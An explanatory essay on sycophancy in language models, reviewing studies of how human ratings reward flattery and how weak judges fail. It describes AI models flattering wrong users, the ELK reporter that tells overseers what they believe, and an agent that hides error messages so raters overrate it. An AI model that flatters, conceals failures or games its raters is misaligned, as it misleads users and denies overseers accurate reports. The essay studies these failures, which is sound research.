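Perez and colleagues were the first to report flattery in language models systematically, in 2022, using test questions written by language models. In a typical question, a user describes her background and politics, then asks something with two possible answers, one of which fits her views. Larger models picked that answer more often. Perez and colleagues suspected that flaws in human ratings were to blame, as Ajeya Cotra had in a 2021 blog post. In their own tests, however, RLHF made little difference.

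Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, followed this up in 2023. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* they tested five assistants of the time (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) on four tasks, mostly in free text:

- They asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a maths solution, with or without a line such as "I really like the poem" or "I wrote the poem". Comments were warmer when the user liked or had written the text, and harsher when she disliked it.
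- They questioned answers the assistant had just given. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They tentatively suggested a wrong answer along with the question. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected and GPT-4 the least.
- They credited famous poems to the wrong poet. Claude 2 discussed John Donne's "Song" as a work by Sylvia Plath, although it could name Donne when asked who wrote it.

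Developers had trained all five assistants partly on human ratings, so the ratings might explain why all five behaved this way. But the assistants had also learned from human writing, in which people often defer to each other. To find out what the raters preferred, Sharma and colleagues had to look at the ratings themselves.

### What predicts a rater's choice

They drew 15,000 pairs of answers at random from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

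$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if answer A has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters cared about that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the reward gap split into one term per feature. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the 23 features captured nearly all the information that a reward model could use.

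No single feature had a large effect. The strongest raised an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of Sharma and colleagues' analysis. Raters also favored truthful answers, but when truthfulness and every other listed feature were equal, they favored the answer that matched the user's beliefs.

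The feature also counts answers that aren't flattery. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", whether stated or implied. If a user asks for a vegetarian recipe, an answer without meat matches her preferences and is a better answer. Agreeing with a user who is right also counts as a match. Including truthfulness as a separate feature helps to distinguish these cases from flattery, but only as far as GPT-4 judged truth correctly. The regression therefore shows that raters liked answers that suited the user, but not how often those answers should have corrected her.

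### Flattering answers against corrections

A second experiment dealt with this problem by using only users who were wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. In one example, a user says he thinks the sun is yellow when seen from space. The flattering answer agrees and claims that NASA's cameras have filters that make the sun look white. The helpful correction explains that the atmosphere scatters blue light, so the sun looks yellow only from the ground. There is also a bare correction, which says only that the claim is wrong.

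Five crowdworkers compared the flattering answer with the helpful correction for each misconception. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. At the hardest level, the average crowdworker chose the flattering answer in over 35% of cases, according to the October 2023 version of the paper. A majority vote among the five gave better results than a single worker's choice.

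Even in the worst case, then, raters still favoured the truth on average. A 65–35 split gives the correction a reward advantage of about 0.6, so training on such ratings would reduce flattery on a typical hard misconception. It could still increase flattery on the misconceptions where most raters preferred the flattering answer.

The comparison also favored flattery, because the researchers generated 4,096 flattering answers to each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They wanted to imitate a very capable flatterer, so the 35% figure does not estimate how often raters fall for ordinary answers. The raters also had no internet access and were not the people who held the mistaken belief. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether a stranger could spot a convincing falsehood, and could not show how someone rates an answer that contradicts her own opinion.

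The reward model used to train Claude 2 did somewhat worse than the crowdworkers. It scored the flattering answer above the helpful correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions, and above the bare correction 95% of the time across all difficulty levels. The second result is weaker evidence of a preference for flattery, because a bare correction such as "that doesn't seem right to me" is a poor answer even when it is true.

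### Some flattery fell under optimisation

This reward model does not seem to favour flattery across the board, because selecting answers with it did not increase every kind. Sharma and colleagues tried two methods. With best-of-N selection from up to 32 answers, biased feedback increased, but agreement with wrong suggestions and repetition of the user's mistakes both fell. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and repetition of mistakes both increased, while agreement with wrong suggestions barely changed. The same reward model therefore reduced repetition of mistakes under one method and increased it under the other. The two methods started from different models and used different prompts, and the theory in the previous section allows for both outcomes.

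A further comparison suggests that the reward model could often identify the truthful answer but gave it too little weight. When the researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees, the same reward model consistently chose less flattering answers. They also instructed a model to flatter and had it write 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. An ideal judge that always ranked truthful answers first still selected a flattering answer for about 25% of these misconceptions, compared with about 75% for the ordinary reward model.

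Claude 2 was already flattering users when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalised flattery would have removed the habit, and this one did not. This is a weaker criticism of the ratings than saying they created the habit. It also doesn't apply only to human raters, because AI judgements supplied the harmlessness part of the reward model's training data.

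### Small margins, and the problem of warmth

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, looked for a broader kind of flattery, in which an assistant protects the user's self-image. GPT-4o marked whether answers validated the user's feelings, gave indirect advice, or accepted the user's framing of the situation without questioning it. The researchers compared preferred with rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets, and did the same for 10,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF.

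| Share of answers marked for | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

Preferred answers were significantly more validating and more indirect in both samples, by one to six percentage points. They did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing, the measure closest to endorsing a false claim. These raters largely rewarded the manner of an answer. One of the three advice datasets, UltraFeedback, used GPT-4 rather than people as its rater.

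*FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for flattery in multi-turn conversations, criticises these measures for counting warmth as sycophancy. Its developers wrote cold replies designed to score as low as possible on all three. The replies passed ELEPHANT's test, but most failed a separate check on whether they validated the user as much as the situation deserved. A rater who prefers a kind answer to a curt one may therefore appear to reward flattery.

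The same confusion can arise when researchers look inside a model. Yang and colleagues gave each of three models 450 multiple-choice questions from users who stated their opinions, then compared the model's internal activity when it chose the answer that agreed with the user and when it chose the other. They used the average difference to define a direction associated with flattery. When they ran preference data through the models, preferred answers lay further along this direction than rejected ones in all three model families. But the datasets that scored highest tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect cheerfulness. GPT models had also judged much of the data, which makes it poor evidence about human raters.

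### Three datasets and 41,783 examples

To tell flattery from warranted agreement, someone has to check whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, did this for a large set of human ratings in October 2026. They took up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to judge whether each claim was valid and then to rate each answer on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating her.

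The main measure is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. Raters in Community Alignment chose one answer from four, so each choice counts as three comparisons.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
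| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

The gap is positive but small in all three datasets, and the most common result is a tie, where both answers agree equally. When one answer was more agreeable, raters preferred it 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Raters can't favour agreement in a tie, so part of the difference between the datasets comes from the answers they were given.

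The argument about flattery depends on what happens when the user is wrong, and here the datasets part ways:

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, user not open to criticism | +19.3% | +21.8% | +8.6% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
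| Invalid, user open to criticism | +6.7% | −3.5% | +4.1% |

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with her sister and draws a conclusion that the facts don't support. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer to claims like hers won far more often than it lost, but in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often. When Chatbot Arena users were wrong but had invited criticism, the preference for agreement disappeared and may have reversed.

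Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted outright failures, where an answer accepts a claim it should have challenged. When only one of the two answers failed, raters preferred it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Because such pairs were a minority, the overall gaps were only 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 percentage points.

Raters also disliked answers that challenged a user who was right. Preferred answers were less likely to do this, by 4.1 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 2.5 in HH-RLHF and 0.7 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, the penalty for wrongly contradicting the user was about twice as large as the reward for wrongly agreeing. Some of the overall preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

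### How far to trust the grading

The smaller figures are less reliable because the grader makes errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two more language models grade many of the same pairs. With all three graders, the gap was positive in every dataset and smallest in Community Alignment. But any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, only 54 to 61% of the time. Their estimates of the gap in HH-RLHF ranged from 7.1% to 10.6%.

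If these errors are random, they shrink the measured gaps, and raters' real preference for agreement is stronger than the tables show. But if the graders tend to see agreement in any well-written, pleasant answer, the errors widen the gaps, because raters prefer such answers anyway. The study also did not try to hold other qualities constant, which Sharma and colleagues' regression did try to do, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was longer or better informed.

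### Learning the wrong lesson from good ratings

Much of the preference for agreement in these datasets is warranted, because many users are right. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that this preference can still teach a model what Shapira and colleagues call an "agreement is good" heuristic.

A reward model could learn to favour agreement even if raters have no bias towards it. Suppose 80% of the users in a dataset are right, and raters choose the true answer 75% of the time, whether or not it agrees with the user. The agreeing answer then wins 65% of all comparisons ($0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25$). A reward model that can't distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong will fit the ratings best by giving agreement a bonus of $\ln(65/35)$, or about 0.62, on every prompt, including those where the user is wrong.

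A reward model that could tell true claims from false ones would do better, adding 1.10 for agreeing with users who are right and subtracting 1.10 for agreeing with users who are wrong. In practice a reward model can identify only some errors, so we would expect it to favour corrections when the error is obvious and agreement when a claim is harder to judge. The Claude 2 reward model did favour flattery more often on misconceptions that Claude 2 rated plausible. But the crowdworkers also made more mistakes on those misconceptions, so the reward model may just have reproduced their mistakes.

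Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how often each kind of claim occurs and reweighting the data before training. In the example, giving equal weight to users who are right and users who are wrong would reduce the bonus to zero without any new ratings. They did not train a model on the human preferences in any of the three datasets, so they did not directly test either the problem or the remedy.

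### Who rates, and in what role

Raters in Chatbot Arena side with users who are wrong about a moral question, while raters in Community Alignment do not. One possible explanation is that the raters had different personal stakes in the answer. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on replies to their own messages, and few people enjoy being told they treated someone badly. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF only imagined having written the request, so they had less reason to mind a correction, and their gap on invalid moral claims was only 3.4%.

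This explanation fits the results when they are split by how much harm a wrong endorsement could do. As the potential harm rose from low to high, the gap in favour of agreement grew from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. A crowdworker playing a part may become more careful when a mistake could hurt someone, whereas a user with a serious problem of her own may want reassurance even more. The results for factual claims fit less well. If pride in one's own opinions explained everything, Chatbot Arena should also show larger gaps than HH-RLHF on factual claims, but its gaps were no larger on valid and contested ones.

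The instructions raters receive may matter as much as who the raters are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's focus on differences in values may have led its annotators to judge answers more deliberately. In a separate experiment, they found that instructions can also sway the ratings of AI judges.

The raters' backgrounds are a third possibility, since Community Alignment drew on five countries. But even among its American annotators, preferences varied with the type of claim. They favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.1 percentage points when users made invalid factual claims, but the less agreeable answer by 14.2 points when users made contested claims about themselves. Each figure is rough because it rests on only about a hundred choices, but together they make it hard to describe even one country's raters as simply for or against agreement.

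The answers themselves also differed. HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and its assistants seem to have wrongly contradicted users more often than later ones. The two answers differed in whether they did this in 14% of its pairs, compared with 8.5% in Chatbot Arena and 3% in Community Alignment. When one answer wrongly contradicts the user, raters are right to choose the one that agrees. The three datasets differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

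### A local lean, and why it can matter

On some subjects, with some users and under some ways of collecting ratings, raters favour answers that agree with a user who is wrong. The clearest case is moral claims in Chatbot Arena. This limited preference is enough for the argument that training on approval can reward flattery. The evidence does not support the broader claim that people generally prefer flattery to correction. Crowdworkers usually chose a well-explained correction, even over a falsehood that researchers had selected for its appeal.

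A small average gap can include a large effect on particular prompts. Chatbot Arena's overall gap of 8.6% includes both the 23.4% gap on invalid moral claims and the slight preference for challenge when a mistaken user had invited criticism. A model trained on such ratings could learn to correct users who ask for criticism and reassure those who don't, which would look like tact to someone who examined only the average. Optimisation can also amplify a slight preference. The 56% preference in Sharma and colleagues' regression would take a model from agreeing 30% of the time to 83% at an optimisation strength of 10, if nothing else in the reward opposed it.

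Raters who are indifferent between agreement and correction would not solve the problem either, because both would earn the same reward and training would leave the balance between them unchanged. Yang and colleagues found that models in all three families they tested already flattered users before preference training, and indifferent raters would leave that flattery in place. Removing it requires raters who can recognise a correction and reliably prefer it.

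## What it means to have no independent judge of truth

Raters who can recognise a correction and reliably prefer it may be hard to find. This worry is much older than AI. In Plato's *Gorgias* (W.R.M. Lamb's 1925 translation, Perseus Digital Library), Socrates imagines a cook and a doctor competing before a jury of boys over which of them understands healthy and harmful food. He predicts that "the doctor would starve to death". He says that cookery poses as medicine, and calls it a kind of flattery because it "aims at the pleasant and ignores the best".

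Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates turns the contest into a trial. The cook tells the children that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and makes them drink bitter draughts, whereas he himself gave them plenty of nice things to eat. The doctor can truthfully answer, "All this I did, my boys, for your health", but Socrates expects this to cause an outcry. Nobody has bribed the children, and much of what the cook tells them is accurate, though incomplete, but they are still in no position to reach the right verdict.

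### What the jury lacks

The children on the jury can taste a meal, but they can't see how years of such meals affect the body. Socrates remarks earlier that many people seem healthy when only a doctor or an athletic trainer could tell that they are not. The jurors are also the patients, so each is ruling on his own discomfort. They respond to the speeches, and the cook's is more pleasant to hear. Because they all like sweets, a jury of five hundred would make the same mistake as a jury of five.

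Each defect corresponds to something that an independent judge of truth needs: access to the facts, independence from the user's view, independence from the answer's persuasiveness, and errors that other judges do not share. Let $T$ stand for whether an answer is true, $V$ for the judge's verdict, $u$ for the user's view and $s$ for how persuasive the answer is. Independence from the user and from the answer's style then means

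$$P(V \mid T, u, s) = P(V \mid T)$$

Such a judge may still make mistakes, but once we know whether the answer is true, knowing who asked or how well it reads doesn't help us predict the verdict. A coin toss also satisfies the equation, so we separately require access to the facts, which means $V$ has to depend on $T$. For groups of judges, the requirement about shared errors means that, given the truth, one judge's mistake shouldn't make another's more likely.

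A judge can meet some of these requirements and fail others. A stranger who rates the replies to the woman with the amoxicillin has no stake in her opinion, but he may share it. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot about her own medication and then votes on the reply has the knowledge, but she is judging her own case. The doctors who blamed ulcers on stress in 1975 had training and no reason to flatter anyone, but they all made the same mistake. A program that checks a sum meets all four requirements.

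Socrates also says that if the body judged cookery and medicine only by the pleasure they gave it, with no soul to tell them apart, "everything would be jumbled together". A thumbs-up is close to that kind of judgment, since it records only that the answer pleased the user.

### Why nobody may be able to judge

A judge can be missing for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Obstacle | Example | What would supply a judge |
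|---|---|---|
| Checking costs too much | Drug advice in thousands of replies | Time and money |
| The question exceeds the raters | A claim at the edge of a science | More capable judges |
| The evidence is hidden | Whether an AI agent's installation worked | Access to the full record |
| Experts disagree | The effect of minimum wages on employment | More research, perhaps |
| No agreed fact exists | Which of two goldfish poems is better | Nothing |

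Cost is the easiest obstacle to remove. A pharmacist who spent ten minutes on each of the 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model would need 5,500 hours, or about three years of full-time work. A company can afford that or ask her to check only a sample.

Money helps much less when no available judge can assess the answer. Evans and colleagues compare the extreme case to asking a hunter-gatherer to judge whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. If evaluators penalise claims that they can't verify, users lose accurate answers in areas where the system outperforms people. But if evaluators let such claims pass, the system can make false claims without penalty. In 2021 Evans and colleagues wrote that groups of experts still beat AI on almost every question, but they expected this to end if AI progress continued.

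Where people simply have different tastes, there is no fact for a judge to report, and catching flattery takes a test of consistency instead.

### Why the ratings cannot reveal a shared mistake

Suppose raters label 1,000 answers as true or false and get 100 wrong. The errors all come from their belief that antibiotics cure colds, which leads them to label every answer that agrees as true and every answer that denies it as false. A reward model that tracks the truth predicts 900 of the labels, while one that tracks the raters' beliefs predicts all 1,000.

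Developers usually choose between models by testing them on ratings held out from training. That doesn't help here, because new ratings from the same raters contain the same mistake in about the same proportion. The truth-tracking model therefore scores about 90% and the belief-tracking model 100%. Collecting more ratings only makes developers more confident in the wrong choice. Asking the raters to check each other's work doesn't help either, because they agree on every answer, so nothing in the ratings distinguishes the 100 errors from the rest.

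A few labels can outweigh even a strong initial presumption that the ratings track the truth. Suppose that, before seeing any labels, a developer thinks the truth-tracking model is a million times more likely than the belief-tracking model to be the right account of the ratings, and that each model gives 95% probability to the label it predicts. Whenever the models predict different labels and the raters choose the one that matches their own belief, the odds shift towards the belief-tracking model by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19. The developer has 100 such labels, and just five shift the odds by a factor of about 2.5 million, which is enough to outweigh the initial presumption.

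The argument applies only to errors that a model can predict. If the raters had clicked wrongly on 100 answers at random, no model could predict which ones they would get wrong in the next batch, and the truth-tracking model would do as well as any other. The argument also applies only to these ratings, not to evidence in general. If a pharmacist checked just 30 of the answers, chosen at random, she would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the errors. A few verdicts from somebody who doesn't share the misconception would help the developers more than additional ratings would.

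Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a questioner who trains an AI by labelling true answers right and false answers wrong. If he is wrong about one answer, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits all the labels, but "tell the questioner what he thinks is true" still does. If he makes no mistakes, both rules fit equally well, so the labels can't determine which one the AI learns.

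### Reporting what is so, or what a person would think

The essay draws on *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a technical report from the Alignment Research Center. The report describes an imaginary AI system that controls a vault's sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. For each possible sequence of actions, a network predicts what the vault's camera will show, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted scene looks best to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the diamond is gone.

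If the network correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show, something inside it must represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge and ask how to extract it. The obvious method is to train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the network's internal computations. People train it on simple scenes that they fully understand.

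Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* converts the network's own representation of the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and reports that. They give the same answers as long as the person is right. When a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

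The human simulator corresponds to the reward model that predicts all 1,000 labels. If the people who label the scenes make any systematic mistake, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces that mistake. If they make no mistakes, the outcome depends on the training method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

A preference for simple rules could favour the human simulator over the direct translator, even though the network has already computed where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a network that represents the world atom by atom. Picking out the atoms that make up a diamond could then take a more complicated function than imitating a person's judgement.

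The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of outside proposals, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the network's internal state. A human simulator works only from what a person would see, but it could still earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider. Its answers would then vary without telling anyone more about the vault. These worst-case arguments show that a method could fail, not that it usually would.

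A human simulator flatters a user when it imitates that user, which is a particular danger when users rate their own conversations. If it instead imitates a typical labeller, it gives everyone the same answer and will contradict a user who knows better.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters ordinarily face a less extreme version of the problem with the camera in the vault. A rater who compares two replies about amoxicillin reads the text but never learns what happened to the woman afterwards. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what RLHF does when raters see only part of what an AI agent did. They assume that a rater uses the visible part to form a belief about the rest, then prefers whichever run seems better on average under that belief.

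On any one run, the rater may overestimate or underestimate how well things went. Write $J$ for the average true value of what a policy does and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average value in the rater's eyes. The difference between them is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

RLHF maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, and Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both measured against a reference policy such as the best one. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better to the rater and increases the rater's average overestimate of its performance. In *overjustification*, the policy reduces the average underestimate but actually performs worse, because it spends effort on proving how well it did. They give the example of a PhD student who spends a whole hour-long meeting justifying last week's work to an adviser,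 leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that, if any given state of the world always looks the same to the rater, a policy that RLHF wrongly ranks above the best one must do at least one of these. This follows from the equation because the preferred policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so it must have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate.

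The main example is a software agent that has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs them. The rater sees only a log. Installing the drivers and stopping is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. An attempt at CUDA that fails with an error message is worth −4. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages. A failed attempt with that command is worth −5, since the rater would rather know about the failure.

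A hidden failure leaves exactly the same log as an agent that installed the drivers and stopped. Suppose the rater thinks the two explanations equally likely. He then values that log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5, which is better than the −4 he assigns to a visible failure. If the installation works half the time, the averages are:

| | True value | Value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
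| Error messages hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training therefore favours hiding the errors, even though the rater would object if he knew. To prevent this, he would have to be more than 83% sure that a failure was hidden when the log shows no errors.

Suspicion can also lead raters to reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should install the drivers and stop. A rater who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values the resulting log at −4.4. An open attempt at CUDA averages −2.5, so the rater prefers it. Training then favours an installation that fails nine times in ten, because the error message shows that the agent concealed nothing. This is overjustification, and it means that telling raters to be more sceptical is not a general remedy.

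Lang and colleagues also ask whether a training method could correct for what the rater can't see if developers knew exactly how he forms his beliefs. In simulations with artificial raters, such a method found the best policy in three of four settings, but it failed in the first version of the hidden-error example. There, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings determine only an average of the two outcomes' values. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with the messages suppressed fits every rating, and it encourages the agent to suppress them. So even with unlimited ratings and a perfect model of the rater, developers can be unable to identify the correct reward function.

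These results come from proofs and very small simulations in which the rater is far more consistent than real people, an assumption Lang and colleagues consider optimistic. Experiments are needed to show whether language models learn to exploit real raters in this way.

### What more raters can and cannot do

A natural objection is that individual mistakes wash out in a crowd. When mistakes are independent and most raters are more often right than wrong, they do. If 101 raters judge independently and each is right with probability $q$, the chance that the majority is right is

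$$\sum_{j=51}^{101} \binom{101}{j}\, q^{\,j}\,(1-q)^{101-j}$$

At $q = 0.6$, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared misconception makes each rater right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

Real questions are a mixture. Suppose one in ten involves the misconception. A single rater is then right 58% of the time, and the majority of 101 raters is right 88% of the time. No larger crowd of the same kind could get beyond 90%, and almost all the remaining mistakes concern the misconception. On those questions, a single rater is wrong 60% of the time and the majority is wrong 98% of the time.

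If developers train on individual choices, the false answer wins 60% of its comparisons and gets 0.41 more reward under the Bradley–Terry formula. If they train on majority verdicts, it wins 98% and gets 3.9 more. Majority voting reduces noise in the labels overall, but it makes them more consistently wrong where raters share a mistaken belief.

Weaker forms of dependence also reduce the benefit of voting. If the correlation between any two raters' votes is $\rho$, the average of $n$ votes is as stable as the average of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of the 101 raters' votes is about as stable as that of nine independent raters. Voting helped Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers, but mainly on misconceptions that most of them could recognize as false.

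### Learning the truth from cases that people can check

Developers could train a model only on questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that its truthfulness carries over to the rest. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the network has already worked out what is going on and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. Evans and colleagues say it is very unclear whether the truthfulness would carry over.

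A model that tracks belief has to learn where belief departs from the truth. Learning this can help it predict ratings because some misconceptions are common and affect many answers. If the 100 errors came from 100 unrelated misconceptions, few of them would turn up again in held-out ratings, and a model would gain little by learning them. A language model may also already represent what people believe at least as well as what is true, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text by people who hold the common misconceptions.

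The Claude 2 reward model chose less flattering answers after a request for truthfulness, and this is evidence for both sides. It suggests that the model could already recognise the truth to some extent, which would make it more plausible that training on checkable cases generalises to uncheckable ones. But training on ordinary ratings had not been enough to produce that generalisation.

Christiano and colleagues reason that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, training can tolerate an error rate in the checkable labels well below one in 10,000. They regard labelling errors as easier to deal with than inductive bias, and suggest several ways to reduce the damage. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. They could also find the few labels that have an outsized effect on what the model learns, then discard or recheck them.

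Both ideas should work well for slips and guesses. They are less promising for the rater who is sure that antibiotics cure colds, because he has no doubts that would make him abstain, and he will probably give the same label if the developers ask him to check it again. Everyone involved may think a question can be safely checked and still get it wrong.

### When an imperfect judge is good enough

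No judge is perfect, and people still learn from fallible teachers and examiners. Lang and colleagues give this optimism some formal support. They prove that when the ratings contain enough information to determine the true values, a small error in the developers' model of the rater's beliefs leads to only a small error in the values they infer.

When a judge scores answers directly, the kind of error he makes matters as much as the number of errors. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are initially true, 39% are falsehoods the judge catches, and 1% are falsehoods he misses. The judge gives a reward of 1 to every answer he accepts and 0 to the rest. In the exact solution used earlier, training at an optimisation strength of 10 raises the share of true answers to 98%. The undetected falsehoods also become more common, but no faster than the true answers do.

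Now suppose the judge misses the same 1%, but these falsehoods are so persuasive that he scores them 1.5. At strength 4 they make up 11% of the model's answers, and at strength 10, 71%. The judge catches as many falsehoods as before, but his errors now depend on how persuasive an answer is, so stronger optimisation makes the model produce more of the falsehoods he misses. An imperfect judge can therefore be good enough if the falsehoods he misses score no better than the truth, or if developers don't optimise very hard against his scores. Experiments that train models with weak judges can test how often those conditions hold.

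### Institutions that would judge what AI systems state

Better raters won't settle questions on which experts disagree, and some researchers have looked to institutions instead. Evans and colleagues propose a certification body, which would test AI systems before release, and an adjudication body, which would rule on statements people reported afterwards. Both would look for *negligent falsehoods*, statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

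An adjudicator would first estimate how likely the statement is to be false, using all the evidence available, including any that emerged after the statement was made. It would then ask whether AI systems could have recognised the likely falsehood at the time. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that sells hats and tells customers that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type. If almost all comparable systems would have described the hats more accurately, the statement was negligent. The particular system's ability doesn't affect this judgment, because if it did, companies could excuse falsehoods by deploying weak models.

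One proposal for contested questions is to penalise overconfidence rather than decide which side is right. A system would fail if it flatly asserted that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment. It would pass if it said that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, but that many people read the evidence differently. This would catch some flattery without a judge who knows the answer. If a model tells one user that minimum wages obviously destroy jobs and another that they obviously don't, it is overconfident both times.

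The proposal also allows for experts being wrong. Evans and colleagues would let a system make almost any claim with suitable caveats, and they want adjudicators to treat many rulings as provisional. Under their rules, a system in 1975 could have stated that an infection might cause stomach ulcers, as long as it added that most doctors disagreed.

One objection is that such standards could mislead the people they are meant to protect. They apply mainly to what a system states, so the reply that praised the woman for looking after herself and mentioned regular doses could meet them. Caveats can also mislead. If a system that knows a great deal about medicine says it has no idea whether a vaccine is safe, the listener will reasonably take that as a bad sign. A certificate of truthfulness could make matters worse by making users less wary of the kinds of misleading reply that the standards don't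 cover.

Evans and colleagues accept that a system could cherry-pick evidence and still meet a narrow standard, and they suggest that users could reduce the bias by asking follow-up questions. That is a reasonable defence when a user suspects bias, but one who has just been told she was right has little reason to ask.

Treating contested questions leniently also requires someone to decide which questions are contested. People who feel strongly about an issue often deny that anyone honestly disagrees about it, so an adjudicator can take sides just by declaring a question settled.

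The other main reply is that someone will capture the institution. Evans and colleagues take this seriously, and mention the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government might appoint sympathetic adjudicators, whose early rulings could persist as precedents or through AI systems the institution had already approved. They suggest having several separate bodies as a safeguard, though they admit this gives a group more chances to capture one. They also suggest decentralised bodies modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets, and propose treating it as a warning sign if an AI system is forbidden to express some opinion even with caveats.

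A more pessimistic view is that we should expect capture by default. Governments and companies value control over what AI systems may say, and they have more power to get it than people who merely care about the truth. On this view, the strongest reason to have several bodies is that one of them might escape capture.

Evans and colleagues' proposal looks most useful for questions that experts can settle but raters can't, such as whether antibiotics cure colds. A well-funded body would have better access to the facts than the raters, and no stake in the user's opinion. The proposal is weaker where nearly everyone holds the same comforting but false belief. A body that depends on public trust could lose it by ruling against that belief, and decentralisation wouldn't help much, because most participants would hold the belief too. The rule on caveats would still allow a system to express doubt,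 but a system that contradicted the belief outright would, like Plato's doctor, be judged by people who preferred the comforting answer.

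## Whether weak judging teaches models to convince rather than be right

In theory, a weak judge can teach a model to be more convincing instead of more accurate. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary RLHF makes models more convincing to real raters without making them more accurate. The best-known experiment, from 2024, found that it does. A 2025 re-examination found that in part of that experiment, the reward model lacked the evidence it needed to reward the truth.

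Most of this research concerns persuasive falsehoods rather than flattery. The person asking usually has no opinion for the model to endorse, so the model can please them only by sounding right or giving good news. But both failures happen because the judge can't tell a true answer from an attractive one.

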